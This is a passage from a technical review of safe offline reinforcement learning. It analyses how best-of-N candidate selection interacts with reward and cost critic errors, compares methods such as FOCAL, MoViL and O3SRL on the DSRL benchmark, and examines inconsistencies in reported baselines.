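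Correlated errors also affect reward and cost estimates differently. If every pair of reward errors has a correlation of 0.75, the expected overestimate of the selected candidate's reward halves, from 1.8 to 0.9 standard deviations with 16 candidates. The shared part of the error shifts all the estimates together and doesn't change which candidate has the highest estimated reward. But a shared error in the cost estimates can put many unsafe actions under the limit at once.

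A trained critic's error for a given state and action is also fixed, so it doesn't average out when the agent returns to that state. With enough draws, the agent will find the most overrated action within its range. A small N works partly because it gives the agent too few draws to find rare errors.

### How far selection can move the policy

Choosing among N draws can only change the policy by a limited amount, however bad the critics are. If the sampling policy proposes some kind of action with probability p, the agent takes that kind of action with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, because at least one draw must contain it. This bound is never more than Np. At σ = 0.1 in the example above, each draw is unsafe with probability 0.135%. With 16 candidates, an agent that always chose an unsafe candidate when it had one would still act unsafely on only 2.1% of steps.

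The same reasoning bounds the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the sampling policy:

KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

Let u be the share of the sampling policy's draws that the selection rule ranks below a given action. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, its density is N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence of the best-of-N policy from the sampling policy is therefore the average of ln(N·u^(N−1)) under that density. Because ln u averages −1/N, this is ln N − (N − 1)/N. Ties between actions can only lower this value.

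The formula comes mainly from research on language models, where "best-of-N" means generating N answers and returning the one a learned reward model scores highest. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is in general only an upper bound, though researchers had often quoted it as an exact value.

The bound on the KL divergence is 0.64 for 4 candidates, 1.83 for 16 and 3.17 for 64. If the sampling policy is normal with standard deviation σ, a KL divergence of 1.83 allows the average action to move by at most 1.9σ, in any number of dimensions. The best of 16 draws moves by nearly that much, 1.8σ on average, when the reward increases steadily in one direction.

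FOCAL's rule fits this argument because it amounts to a single ranking. All actions that pass the check rank above those that fail, with passing actions ordered by estimated reward and failing ones by estimated hazard. But the bound measures distance from FOCAL's trained decoder, which already differs from the logged drivers' behavior, and it applies to only one step. Over 1,000 steps with 16 candidates per step, the bound on the divergence between whole trajectories is about 1,800, which is too loose to rule out much.

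*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for language models, best-of-N can perform as well as any method when N is well chosen and the sampling policy already gives enough probability to good answers. When N is too large, performance drops because best-of-N selects answers that the reward model scores too highly. The paper proposes a more pessimistic selection rule that doesn't deteriorate as N grows. A language model in this setting makes one choice per prompt, but a driving agent makes one at every step, and each choice affects the state it faces next.

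### EMaQ makes N the main control

EMaQ, from Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2021), simplifies BCQ by removing the network that adjusts the sampled actions. It draws N actions from a model of the behaviour policy and trains the critic on the target

r + γ E[max of Q_r(s′, a₁), …, Q_r(s′, a_N)]

With N = 1 candidate, the method evaluates the behaviour policy. As N grows, its estimate approaches the value of always taking the best action the behaviour policy could take. N therefore controls how far the learner may depart from the logged behaviour, in place of a penalty weight.

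In the earlier example, the logged drivers took a good action only 2% of the time. If the critic correctly ranks that action first, an agent that takes the best of 7 draws will choose it 13% of the time, the same probability as under the KL limit. With 105 draws, the probability is 88%, the same as under the support constraint.

A large N is more harmful in training targets than at deployment, because the overestimation carries into later targets. Suppose that all actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Taking the best of 16 then adds about 1.8 to every target, and at γ = 0.99 repeated bootstrapping can turn this into an overestimate of about 175. An agent that compares 16 candidates only when it acts avoids this accumulation. EMaQ has no cost critic, so its N limits how far the policy departs from the logged behaviour but doesn't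 make the policy safer.

### What happened when researchers varied N

Keswani and colleagues ran FOCAL with 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates on five tasks. The table gives normalised return, with normalised cost in brackets.

| N | Hopper | Walker2d | AntRun | BallCircle | BallRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.75 (0.50) | 0.21 (0.00) | 0.52 (0.00) | 0.24 (0.00) |
| 4 | 0.65 (0.23) | 0.71 (0.51) | 0.25 (0.00) | 0.54 (0.00) | 0.25 (0.00) |
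| 16 | 0.83 (0.00) | 0.72 (0.42) | 0.34 (0.00) | 0.55 (0.00) | 0.28 (0.00) |
| 64 | 0.79 (0.00) | 0.69 (0.31) | 0.28 (0.00) | 0.53 (0.00) | 0.25 (0.00) |

With one candidate, the filter has no effect, because the agent takes that candidate whether or not it passes. Yet at N = 1, FOCAL was within the cost limit on all five tasks and had zero cost on three. On these tasks, the agent's safety came mostly from training. The test left out harder tasks such as DroneRun and AntCircle, where a long list of candidates would be most dangerous because FOCAL's critic passed more than a fifth of the actions that preceded a violation.

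Hopper gained the most, with its return rising and its cost falling to zero at N = 16. Some of this gain may come from removing noise. At N = 1 the agent executes a random draw at every step, which is probably worse than the decoder's central action. MoViL and SGPC avoid this problem by including the unperturbed action in the list.

Return fell on every task when the number of candidates rose from 16 to 64. Critic errors would explain this, but so would the way Keswani and colleagues chose N. They picked 16 because it did best in these results, so its returns probably benefited from luck. Most of the drops are also about the same size as the variation between training runs in FOCAL's main results.

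On Walker2d, both cost and return were lower with 64 candidates than with one. Keswani and colleagues suggest that a longer list can favour actions with lower estimated hazard. Their rule favours such actions only when every candidate fails the check, so this fallback is the most likely explanation. Of 64 failing actions, the one with the lowest estimated hazard is probably more cautious, and so slower, than a single failing action.

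*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a second offline test. Its policy, QPT, is a transformer that predicts an action from the last ten steps and targets for future reward and future cost. To get different candidates, QPT adds noise to the reward target but not to the cost target. It then discards actions whose estimated cost exceeds the cost target and chooses the remaining action with the highest Q_r.

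They varied N on the MetaDrive task with hard roads and dense traffic. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three training runs.

| N | Normalised return | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 ± 0.04 | 0.84 ± 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 0.83 ± 0.03 |
| 30 | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0.90 ± 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 0.81 ± 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 0.80 ± 0.03 |

Hu and colleagues describe a steady improvement followed by a decline, which they attribute to biased critics. The explanation is plausible, but the table barely shows the pattern. All five returns lie within 0.04 of each other, about one standard deviation. The only hint of a real difference is the higher cost at N = 30, but that could also be chance, given five settings and three runs each.

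Their critics have a bias that should matter when the agent compares many candidates. The cost critic's target uses the lower of two cost estimates, although the higher one would be more cautious, and the deployed agent then uses the resulting underestimates to choose among candidates.

Another of their experiments, on Hopper, gives a much clearer result. Increasing the number of candidates from one to the full method's 50 raised the return from 0.69 to 0.88 and lowered the cost from 0.51 to 0.45. The gain in return is several times larger than the variation between runs. Comparing candidates therefore helped two quite different methods on Hopper, which makes the FOCAL result there more credible.

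### Two tests outside offline learning

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that trains in simulators on many related tasks. Its networks then stay fixed, and it adapts to a new task by using the record of what has happened so far. Their shield draws N actions from this agent's policy and gives each one the weight

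exp(−max(0, Q_c − remaining budget))

where Q_c is the highest estimate from four cost critics. The shield then picks an action at random in proportion to these weights. Actions that fit the budget all have weight 1, and an action predicted to overspend by 2 has weight 0.14.

This rule has no reward critic and doesn't take a maximum, so a longer list doesn't push it towards more extreme estimates. If half of the policy's actions fit the budget and the other half exceed it by 2, the shield picks an over-budget action 50% of the time with one candidate, 19% with four and about 12% with 32 or more. If the critic is accurate, extra candidates should therefore reduce cost up to a point and then make little difference.

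Kwon and colleagues tried 4, 8, 16 and 32 candidates. On two locomotion tasks, in which HalfCheetah and Ant robots had to run at a target speed, longer lists raised both return and cost. Results hardly changed for two navigation robots. The higher costs may still have been within budget. At the default N = 8, costs on the two locomotion tasks averaged about 0.35, and the budgets ranged from 0 to 5. But a longer list gives the shield more options for avoiding predicted overspending, so the rise in cost suggests that predicted and real costs differed somewhere.

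Their theoretical bound also includes a penalty for random selection, which is the difference between the chosen action's predicted cost and the lowest predicted cost on the list, summed over the episode. The difference at each step tends to grow with N. If all candidates fit the budget and their predicted costs have a standard deviation of 1, it averages 1.0 with 4 candidates and 2.1 with 32. Over hundreds of steps, these differences soon add up to more than budgets of this size. Other terms in the bound can shrink as the list grows, so the overall effect of N isn't clear.

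Liu and colleagues tested SGPC, which learns online, over the widest range of N, from 16 to 1,024. The table shows average return, with cost in brackets. The cost limit is 25.

| Algorithm and task | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 | N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, Hopper | 1,121 (4.0) | 1,079 (41.9) | 1,065 (18.9) | 1,101 (1.0) |
| SAC, Walker2d | 2,831 (1.5) | 2,839 (0.1) | 2,820 (0.0) | 2,840 (12.7) |
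| SAC, PointGoal1 | 19.8 (8.0) | 25.6 (12.6) | 20.0 (9.7) | 19.5 (10.3) |
| TD3, Hopper | 827 (0.7) | 1,119 (10.9) | 1,127 (14.7) | 1,039 (20.6) |
| TD3, Walker2d | 2,851 (11.7) | 2,794 (21.8) | 2,771 (11.1) | 2,812 (5.5) |
| TD3, PointGoal1 | 23.4 (10.2) | 23.3 (9.6) | 22.8 (9.5) | 23.6 (12.6) |

Liu and colleagues conclude that more candidates bring no steady improvement, and the table supports this. Cost has a consistent trend in only one row, TD3 on Hopper, where it rises at every step from 0.7 to 20.6. Selection bias would produce such a rise, but the standard deviation at N = 1,024 is 33. The only average above the limit, 41.9, has a standard deviation of 72.

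The advantage of 64 candidates for SAC on PointGoal1 is probably luck. All five runs evidently succeeded at N = 64. The other three values of N have average returns near 20 and standard deviations near 10, which again suggests that one run in five failed.

### Why the results disagree

None of these experiments isolates a cause, so the explanations here are inferences from comparing them.

The methods differ most obviously in how they select an action. FOCAL and QPT choose the action with the highest estimated reward among those that pass, so each extra candidate strengthens the search for reward. This is consistent with the large gains on Hopper. In SGPC, extra candidates matter only while the policy is over the limit, and even then, 64 times as many candidates reach only about 1.8 times as far in any one direction. SGPC's cost critic can also be corrected with new data.

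How a method filters candidates by cost may matter less than whether it maximizes reward among them. Kwon and colleagues compared their weighted rule with a hard filter, which chooses only among candidates that fit the budget. The two gave similar results in most environments, and the hard filter reduced cost only slightly and inconsistently.

In theory, critic quality should matter a great deal, but the evidence for this is weak. Kwon and colleagues measured how often their cost critic's estimate was at least as high as its one-step target, as a cautious critic's should be. The figure was 71% for HalfCheetah and about 90% for Ant and both navigation robots. HalfCheetah's low figure could explain why its cost rose with N. But it can't explain why Ant's cost also rose, since Ant's critic did as well on this measure as those of the navigation robots, which N hardly affected.

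The number of action dimensions fits the results better. N had little effect on the robots with two-dimensional actions: the navigation robots of Kwon and colleagues, QPT's car, the robots in BallCircle and BallRun, and the PointGoal1 robot under SGPC with TD3. N had the clearest effect on Hopper, which has three action dimensions, HalfCheetah, which has six, and Ant, which has eight. Walker2d is an exception, since it has six but its return changed little under either FOCAL or SGPC.

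Such a pattern is to be expected because random draws find good actions less often in higher dimensions. Suppose that a good action needs every component to fall in the better half of its range. A random draw succeeds 25% of the time in two dimensions and 0.4% of the time in eight. With 16 candidates, the agent finds a good action 99% of the time in two dimensions but only 6% of the time in eight, so a longer list helps much only in eight dimensions. The effective dimension may be even lower for QPT, whose candidates differ only in the reward target. Because the target is a single number, the candidates lie along a curve through the action space, and about ten may be enough to cover it.

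However, the tasks differ in type as well as dimension. The two-dimensional tasks mostly involve steering around obstacles, while the others mostly involve running. Separating the two effects would require experiments that vary N on high-dimensional navigation tasks. Experiments that vary σ and N together would also help. Keswani and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each varied one while holding the other fixed, so their results can't show whether comparing many candidates is safer when the search is narrow, as the one-dimensional example predicts.

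## What the benchmark results show

Most of the offline safety experiments covered so far use tasks from DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning). Liu and colleagues built this benchmark, which includes the MetaDrive logs described at the start. Nearly every new method reports results on it, so it provides most of the evidence on how these methods compare.

### The benchmark

DSRL has 38 tasks in three suites, with about 75,000 logged trajectories in total.

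| Suite | Tasks | Steps per episode | Task | Sources of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | 500–1,000 | Steer a small robot to goals or buttons, push objects, drive in circles, or run | Entering hazards, leaving a safe region, or running too fast |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | 100–500 | Move a ball, car, drone or four-legged robot along a corridor or around a circle | Leaving a safe region or, in the corridor, going too fast |
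| MetaDrive | 9 | 1,000 | Drive a car through traffic | Collisions, leaving the road, or speeding |

For the robot tasks, Liu and colleagues trained several online safe-learning algorithms in the simulators, varying the cost limit during training. They kept the policies fairly random to add variety, then thinned out trajectories with similar total reward and cost. The logs range from very careful to reckless behaviour. A company's logs of a trusted operator would contain much less information about violations.

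The benchmark scores a policy on two numbers:

- normalised return = (return − lowest return in the data) / (highest return in the data − lowest return in the data)
- normalised cost = average episode cost / cost limit

A policy counts as safe if its average normalised cost is 1 or less. The highest returns often come from trajectories with high costs, so a safe policy may be unable to reach a normalised return of 1. Normalised cost depends heavily on the limit. On DroneCircle, a policy that Chemingui and colleagues trained without a cost penalty had an average cost of about 91 per episode, which is a normalised cost of 18.18 at a limit of 5 and 2.27 at a limit of 40.

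Liu and colleagues tested each algorithm at three cost limits and averaged the results. This is lenient, because a method with normalised costs of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.3 averages 0.93 and counts as safe despite exceeding the first limit. By this measure, a policy cloned only from trajectories within the limit was safe on 31 of the 38 tasks, more than any of the six other methods. The next best was CDT, a transformer that predicts actions from targets for return and cost, which was safe on 21.

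Cloning safe trajectories works much worse under a strict limit. It was safe on six of the eight Bullet tasks when Liu and colleagues averaged over limits of 10, 20 and 40, but on only one when Chemingui and colleagues used a limit of 5.

### Two tables from November 2026

MoViL searches near a cloned policy only when its default action fails a safety check. Wang and Zhang tested it on 17 tasks with a cost limit of 10. The table gives average normalised return, with normalised cost in brackets. BCQ-Lag is BCQ with a Lagrange multiplier. LSPC and GSCO both constrain the policy in the latent space of a generative model.

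| Method | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 0.57 (1.71) | 0.64 (4.37) | 2 of 17 |
| CPQ | 0.33 (3.10) | −0.06 (0.12) | 13 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.43 (0.17) | 0.40 (0.38) | 16 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.50 (0.88) | 0.71 (1.09) | 9 of 17 |
| GSCO | 0.52 (0.07) | 0.42 (0.15) | 17 of 17 |
| MoViL | 0.56 (0.04) | 0.58 (0.03) | 17 of 17 |

MoViL's return is almost the same as BCQ-Lag's on Bullet and only 9% lower on MetaDrive, where its cost is less than 1% of BCQ-Lag's. Like MoViL, GSCO is safe on every task, but its return on MetaDrive is much lower.

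MoViL's caution lowers its return compared with LSPC. On the five MetaDrive tasks where LSPC was safe, LSPC's average return was 0.77, against 0.66 for MoViL. LSPC used between 57% and 89% of the allowed cost on those tasks, and MoViL never used more than 7%. Someone who could tolerate a cost of 10 per drive would therefore do better with LSPC on those five tasks. But LSPC broke the limit on the other four tasks, and an offline user has no simulator to find out which tasks those are.

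Keswani and colleagues tested FOCAL, which filters 16 candidate actions at every step, on 26 tasks. They used a limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other suites.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the whole log | 0.49 (7.67) | 0.72 (10.58) | 0.40 (3.21) | 0 of 26 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.52 (12.58) | 0.71 (10.63) | 0.59 (7.48) | 1 of 26 |
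| CPQ | 0.05 (11.51) | 0.32 (5.28) | −0.06 (0.24) | 12 of 26 |
| LSPC | 0.49 (1.29) | 0.43 (0.32) | 0.59 (1.22) | 15 of 26 |
| FISOR | 0.33 (0.39) | 0.39 (0.10) | 0.36 (0.25) | 26 of 26 |
| FOCAL | 0.47 (0.39) | 0.54 (0.17) | 0.35 (0.70) | 26 of 26 |

FOCAL's return is a quarter lower than the cloned policy's on Bullet, an eighth lower on MetaDrive and almost the same on Safety-Gymnasium. Its cost is 78% lower on MetaDrive and at least 95% lower on the other two suites. BCQ-Lag also proposes only actions that resemble logged ones, but this did not make it safe on Bullet, where its return and cost are practically the same as the cloned policy's.

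FISOR is as reliable as FOCAL by this count. FOCAL's return is considerably higher on Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet, but on MetaDrive it has the same return as FISOR and nearly three times the cost. The averages also include tasks where a method was safe because it achieved almost nothing. On the two tasks where a car robot has to press buttons, FOCAL's normalised returns were −0.01 and 0.00, about the same as the worst trajectory in the data.

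MoViL and FOCAL have similar returns on Bullet (0.56 and 0.54). On MetaDrive, MoViL had a return of 0.58 and an average cost of 0.3 per drive, compared with 0.35 and 3.5 for FOCAL. The two papers' different cost limits matter less here than they might, because FOCAL doesn't use its limit in training and MoViL uses only a fixed threshold of 10 to choose trajectories for cloning. At face value, MoViL is clearly better at driving, but the baseline results in the two papers are a reason for caution, as explained later in this section.

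### O3SRL at a limit of 5

O3SRL is the method of Chemingui and colleagues that alternates between offline training on a combined score for reward and cost and updating the penalty weight λ. The usual update requires an estimate of the current policy's cost from the log, which is often badly wrong. O3SRL instead treats the choice of λ as a bandit problem:

1. Choose five possible values of λ between 0 and 5, and give each the same probability.
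2. Draw one value and train the policy for ten gradient steps with that penalty, using TD3+BC.
3. Update the probabilities, favouring values of λ that give the policy a low combined score.
4. Repeat from step 2, 100,000 times in all.

When the policy is over the limit, a large penalty λ gives the lowest combined score, so large penalties become more likely. Small penalties become more likely when the policy is under the limit. The convergence proof applies to an average of all the policies produced during training, but the experiments use only the last one because storing them all would take too much memory.

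At a cost limit of 5, O3SRL was safe on all eight Bullet tasks, with an average return of 0.51 and a normalised cost of 0.16. FISOR and CAPS, which switches between two trained policies, were each safe on six, and both had lower average returns. On DroneCircle, O3SRL's return fell as the limit tightened, from 0.65 at 40 to 0.53 at 20 and 0.49 at 5.

Adapting λ may matter less than the algorithm's design suggests. On DroneCircle with a cost limit of 5, fixing λ at the fourth of the five values gave a return of 0.47 and no cost, about as good as O3SRL's return of 0.49 and cost of 0.23. But the third value led to 2.47 times the allowed cost, and the second to 16.52 times. O3SRL's practical benefit is that users don't need to know the right value in advance.

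Chemingui and colleagues also ran seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 10, and O3SRL was safe on six. FISOR's costs were 14.9 and 18.0 times the limit on two of the tasks, in which a simple robot drives in a circle. Neither of the November papers includes these two tasks, so FISOR's perfect record over 26 tasks depends partly on which tasks were included. Liu and colleagues had already noticed that many algorithms fail on the Safety-Gymnasium circle tasks but succeed on nearly identical ones in Bullet. They attribute this to the longer episodes and shorter time steps in Safety-Gymnasium.

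### Safe Diffusion Q-learning

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Policies*, put an excess penalty into the training loss of a diffusion policy. Their method, Safe Diffusion Q-learning, minimises

imitation loss − η Q_r(s, a) + λ max(0, Q_c(s, a) − d)

where a is the policy's own action, η and λ are fixed weights, and Q_c is the higher of two cost estimates.

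The method was safe on all 12 benchmark tasks, with normalised costs between 0 and 0.45 and an average return of 0.49. On six of the tasks, it had the highest return of any safe method in the paper's table. On CarRun, however, a policy cloned from safe trajectories did better on both measures, with a return of 0.96 and a cost of 0.01, compared with 0.73 and 0.20 for the method.

Kushwaha and colleagues prove that the trained policy's expected discounted cost is at most

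d + ε + (L₀ + 2ηR_max/(1 − γ))/λ + Δ

Here ε is the error of a cautious cost critic, L₀ is the imitation loss of some safe reference policy, and R_max is the largest possible reward. Δ accounts for the difference between the logged states and the states in which episodes start. With γ = 0.99, η = 1 and rewards of at most 1, the R_max term is 200/λ, so λ must be 200 to reduce it to 1.

The last term is a bigger problem because it is zero only if logged states have the same distribution as starting states, and most logged states come from the middle of an episode. If the two distributions hardly overlap and costs are at most 1 per step, Δ is close to 200, which is twice the largest possible discounted cost. The theorem also assumes that the cost critic's error is at most ε for every state and action, including those not in the log. This assumes away extrapolation error, so the case for the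 method rests on its experiments.

### One algorithm, several scores

Papers that use DSRL usually report results for the same older algorithms, so readers can check the papers against each other. The table compares some entries from four papers, again with normalised cost in brackets. A dash means the paper does not report that entry. Kushwaha and colleagues do not state their limit in units of cost.

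| Entry | MoViL paper, limit 10 | FOCAL paper, limit 5 | O3SRL paper, limit 5 | Safe Diffusion Q-learning paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ, BallRun | 0.85 (13.67) | 0.85 (13.67) | 0.09 (2.20) | 0.85 (13.67) |
| CPQ, CarCircle | 0.49 (4.48) | 0.49 (4.48) | 0.71 (0.00) | 0.49 (4.48) |
| CPQ, BallCircle | 0.40 (4.37) | 0.40 (4.37) | 0.56 (1.11) | 0.66 (0.00) |
| FISOR, DroneRun | 0.41 (0.57) | 0.30 (0.55) | 0.31 (2.52) | – |
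| LSPC, CarCircle | 0.28 (0.04) | 0.62 (0.05) | – | – |
| LSPC, AntRun | 0.94 (1.46) | 0.15 (0.00) | – | – |

Five of CPQ's eight Bullet results are identical in the MoViL and FOCAL papers. They should differ, because the papers use different cost limits and halving the limit doubles the same policy's normalised cost. On BallRun, a normalised cost of 13.67 means an average cost of 68 at a limit of 5 and 137 at a limit of 10. BallRun episodes last at most 100 steps, and the highest trajectory cost in the log is 80.

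Other entries should match across papers but don't. With a cost limit of 5, CPQ's cost on CarCircle is more than four times the limit in one paper and zero in another. FISOR is safe on DroneRun in one paper and unsafe in the other. LSPC's return on AntRun is 0.94 in the MoViL paper and 0.15 in the FOCAL paper.

The standard deviations in the FOCAL paper's table are also odd. For a car robot on the easier button task, the table gives standard deviations in cost of 0.12 for CDT, 0.59 for BCQ-Lag, 5.71 for CPQ and 1.29 for COptiDICE (another older method). Liu and colleagues reported the same four values in 2024, although the average costs in the FOCAL paper are about three to four times as high. The standard deviations match on many other tasks too, so they are a poor guide to how much the older methods vary between training runs.

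Small differences between papers mean little under these conditions, and a new method's lead over an older one depends on which paper's baseline results are right. Some findings are consistent across papers. All three papers that report CPQ on MetaDrive give it a negative average return there, and in all three, BCQ-Lag's average cost is over the limit on every suite. MoViL's large lead over FOCAL on MetaDrive may well be real too, since FISOR's returns there are similar in the two papers (0.40 and 0.36), but someone should run both methods with the same code and the same limit before relying on that lead.

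### What a safe average can hide

The benchmark's safety rule averages over steps, episodes and training runs, and each of these averages can conceal a dangerous policy.

Both November papers trained three policies per task and ran each for 20 episodes. A user will deploy only one policy, so it matters whether all three were safe. The standard deviations that Keswani and colleagues give for FOCAL allow a partial check, because the largest of any three numbers exceeds their average by at least the standard deviation divided by √3. On MetaDrive's task with hard roads and sparse traffic, FOCAL's cost was 0.89 ± 0.22, so at least one of the three policies had a cost of 0.89 + 0.22/√3 = 1.02 or more.

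By this calculation, at least one policy broke the limit on four of the 26 tasks that count as safe. The clearest case is CarGoal2, at 0.65 ± 1.10. Costs can't be negative, so these numbers are possible only if two policies had almost no cost and the third was at about 1.9 times the limit. O3SRL's result on DroneRun, 0.68 ± 1.18, has the same pattern, with one policy at about twice the limit. Wang and Zhang give no standard deviations for their benchmark results, so MoViL can't be checked this way.

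Averaging over episodes also hides violations. FOCAL counts as safe on AntCircle with a normalised cost of 0.76, or 3.8 per episode, but a violation followed 26% of its steps on this task. Since an episode can contribute at most 500 such steps, at least about a quarter of the episodes must have contained a violation. If exactly a quarter did, their average cost was about 15, three times the limit.

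Even a policy with zero cost over 20 episodes could have a violation rate of 14% per episode, by the same calculation as for the 1,000 clean drives earlier. Pooling the 60 episodes from all three policies lowers this to 5%, but only if the policies are equally safe, and the examples above suggest they often aren't. None of these papers reports how many episodes exceeded the limit or how bad the worst one was, although both numbers would be easy to add.

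### Tuning and data quality

Liu and colleagues say they tuned the benchmark's algorithms in the simulators to measure each one's best performance. An offline user couldn't tune them this way.

O3SRL's perfect record at a limit of 5 depends on settings that Chemingui and colleagues could compare in the simulator. With the largest penalty set to 2 instead of 5, five of the eight Bullet tasks went over the limit, one of them by a factor of 13. Training for 100 gradient steps between draws, instead of ten, put two tasks over the limit. Spacing the five penalties evenly, instead of placing more of them at the low end, raised the cost on DroneRun from 0.68 to 1.95.

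MoViL has a similar setting, the minimum probability at which it keeps a state in its safe set. On DroneCircle, raising this threshold from 0.005 to 0.2 substantially reduced both cost and return, but at 0.3 the cost rose again. Wang and Zhang chose 0.1 based on tests on DroneCircle and two other benchmark tasks. The risk of overfitting is smaller than if they had tuned each task separately, because they list one set of values for all 17 tasks and the other two tested tasks were less sensitive to the threshold.

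The size of the log seems to matter less than one might expect. Wang and Zhang trained MoViL's safety classifiers on a quarter of the data, with the cloned policy and cost critic unchanged, and got similar results on three tasks. When Keswani and colleagues cut the whole log to a quarter of its size, FOCAL stayed within the limit on four tasks, although its cost on DroneCircle rose from 0 to 0.53.

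Misleading data may be a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues relabelled up to 10% of high-cost trajectories as high-return and low-cost, to imitate luck or recording errors. Several algorithms got much worse, including CPQ, which earned less return and became more dangerous on Safety-Gymnasium. A baseline cloned from the best safe trajectories could be especially vulnerable, because the filter would pick the mislabelled ones first. Wang and Zhang's experiments don't include such a test.

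In another experiment, Liu and colleagues removed the trajectories with the highest returns from the low-cost half of the data, so that high rewards mostly came with high costs. Algorithms trained on the remaining data usually had higher costs on the Bullet tasks. The reduced data is probably closer to many real logs than the full benchmark data, since people often take risks to get higher rewards.

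### Physical robots

All the scores above come from policies tested in the same simulators that produced their logs. A real robot's surroundings may differ from those in the log, and its sensors and motors change with wear.

Zhu, Ying and Wei, in *Divide and Conquer*, trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, entirely from offline data and ran it in changing surroundings. Their method, SEVPO, uses cautious cost estimates to identify safe states. In those states it maximises reward while staying near the logged behaviour, and in other states it searches for the lowest-cost way back to safety. FOCAL splits safe and unsafe states in a similar way. The abstract presents the robot as a demonstration and gives no number of trials or failure rate, so the result is evidence that a policy trained this way can run on a real robot, but not that the robot is safe.

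*SEVI* (2026) uses a policy that stays near human behaviour only for recovery. The robot learns its main task by practising, and a separate recovery policy takes over when failure seems close, bringing the robot back to a region where the main policy can continue. *SEVI* trains the recovery policy offline with TD3+BC on recordings of people steering the robot out of trouble by remote control. People made these recordings close to the point of failure, where ordinary logs of careful operation have little data. Every version of the system with a recovery policy used the same one, so any difference between those versions comes from the safety critic and the switching rule.

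Strong evidence of safety on hardware would take many more trials than a demonstration. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails on fewer than 1% of runs, researchers would need about 300 runs in a row without a failure. They would also need to run the baseline under the same conditions, because operators' failure rates vary and a 1% rate is an improvement only if the baseline fails more often.
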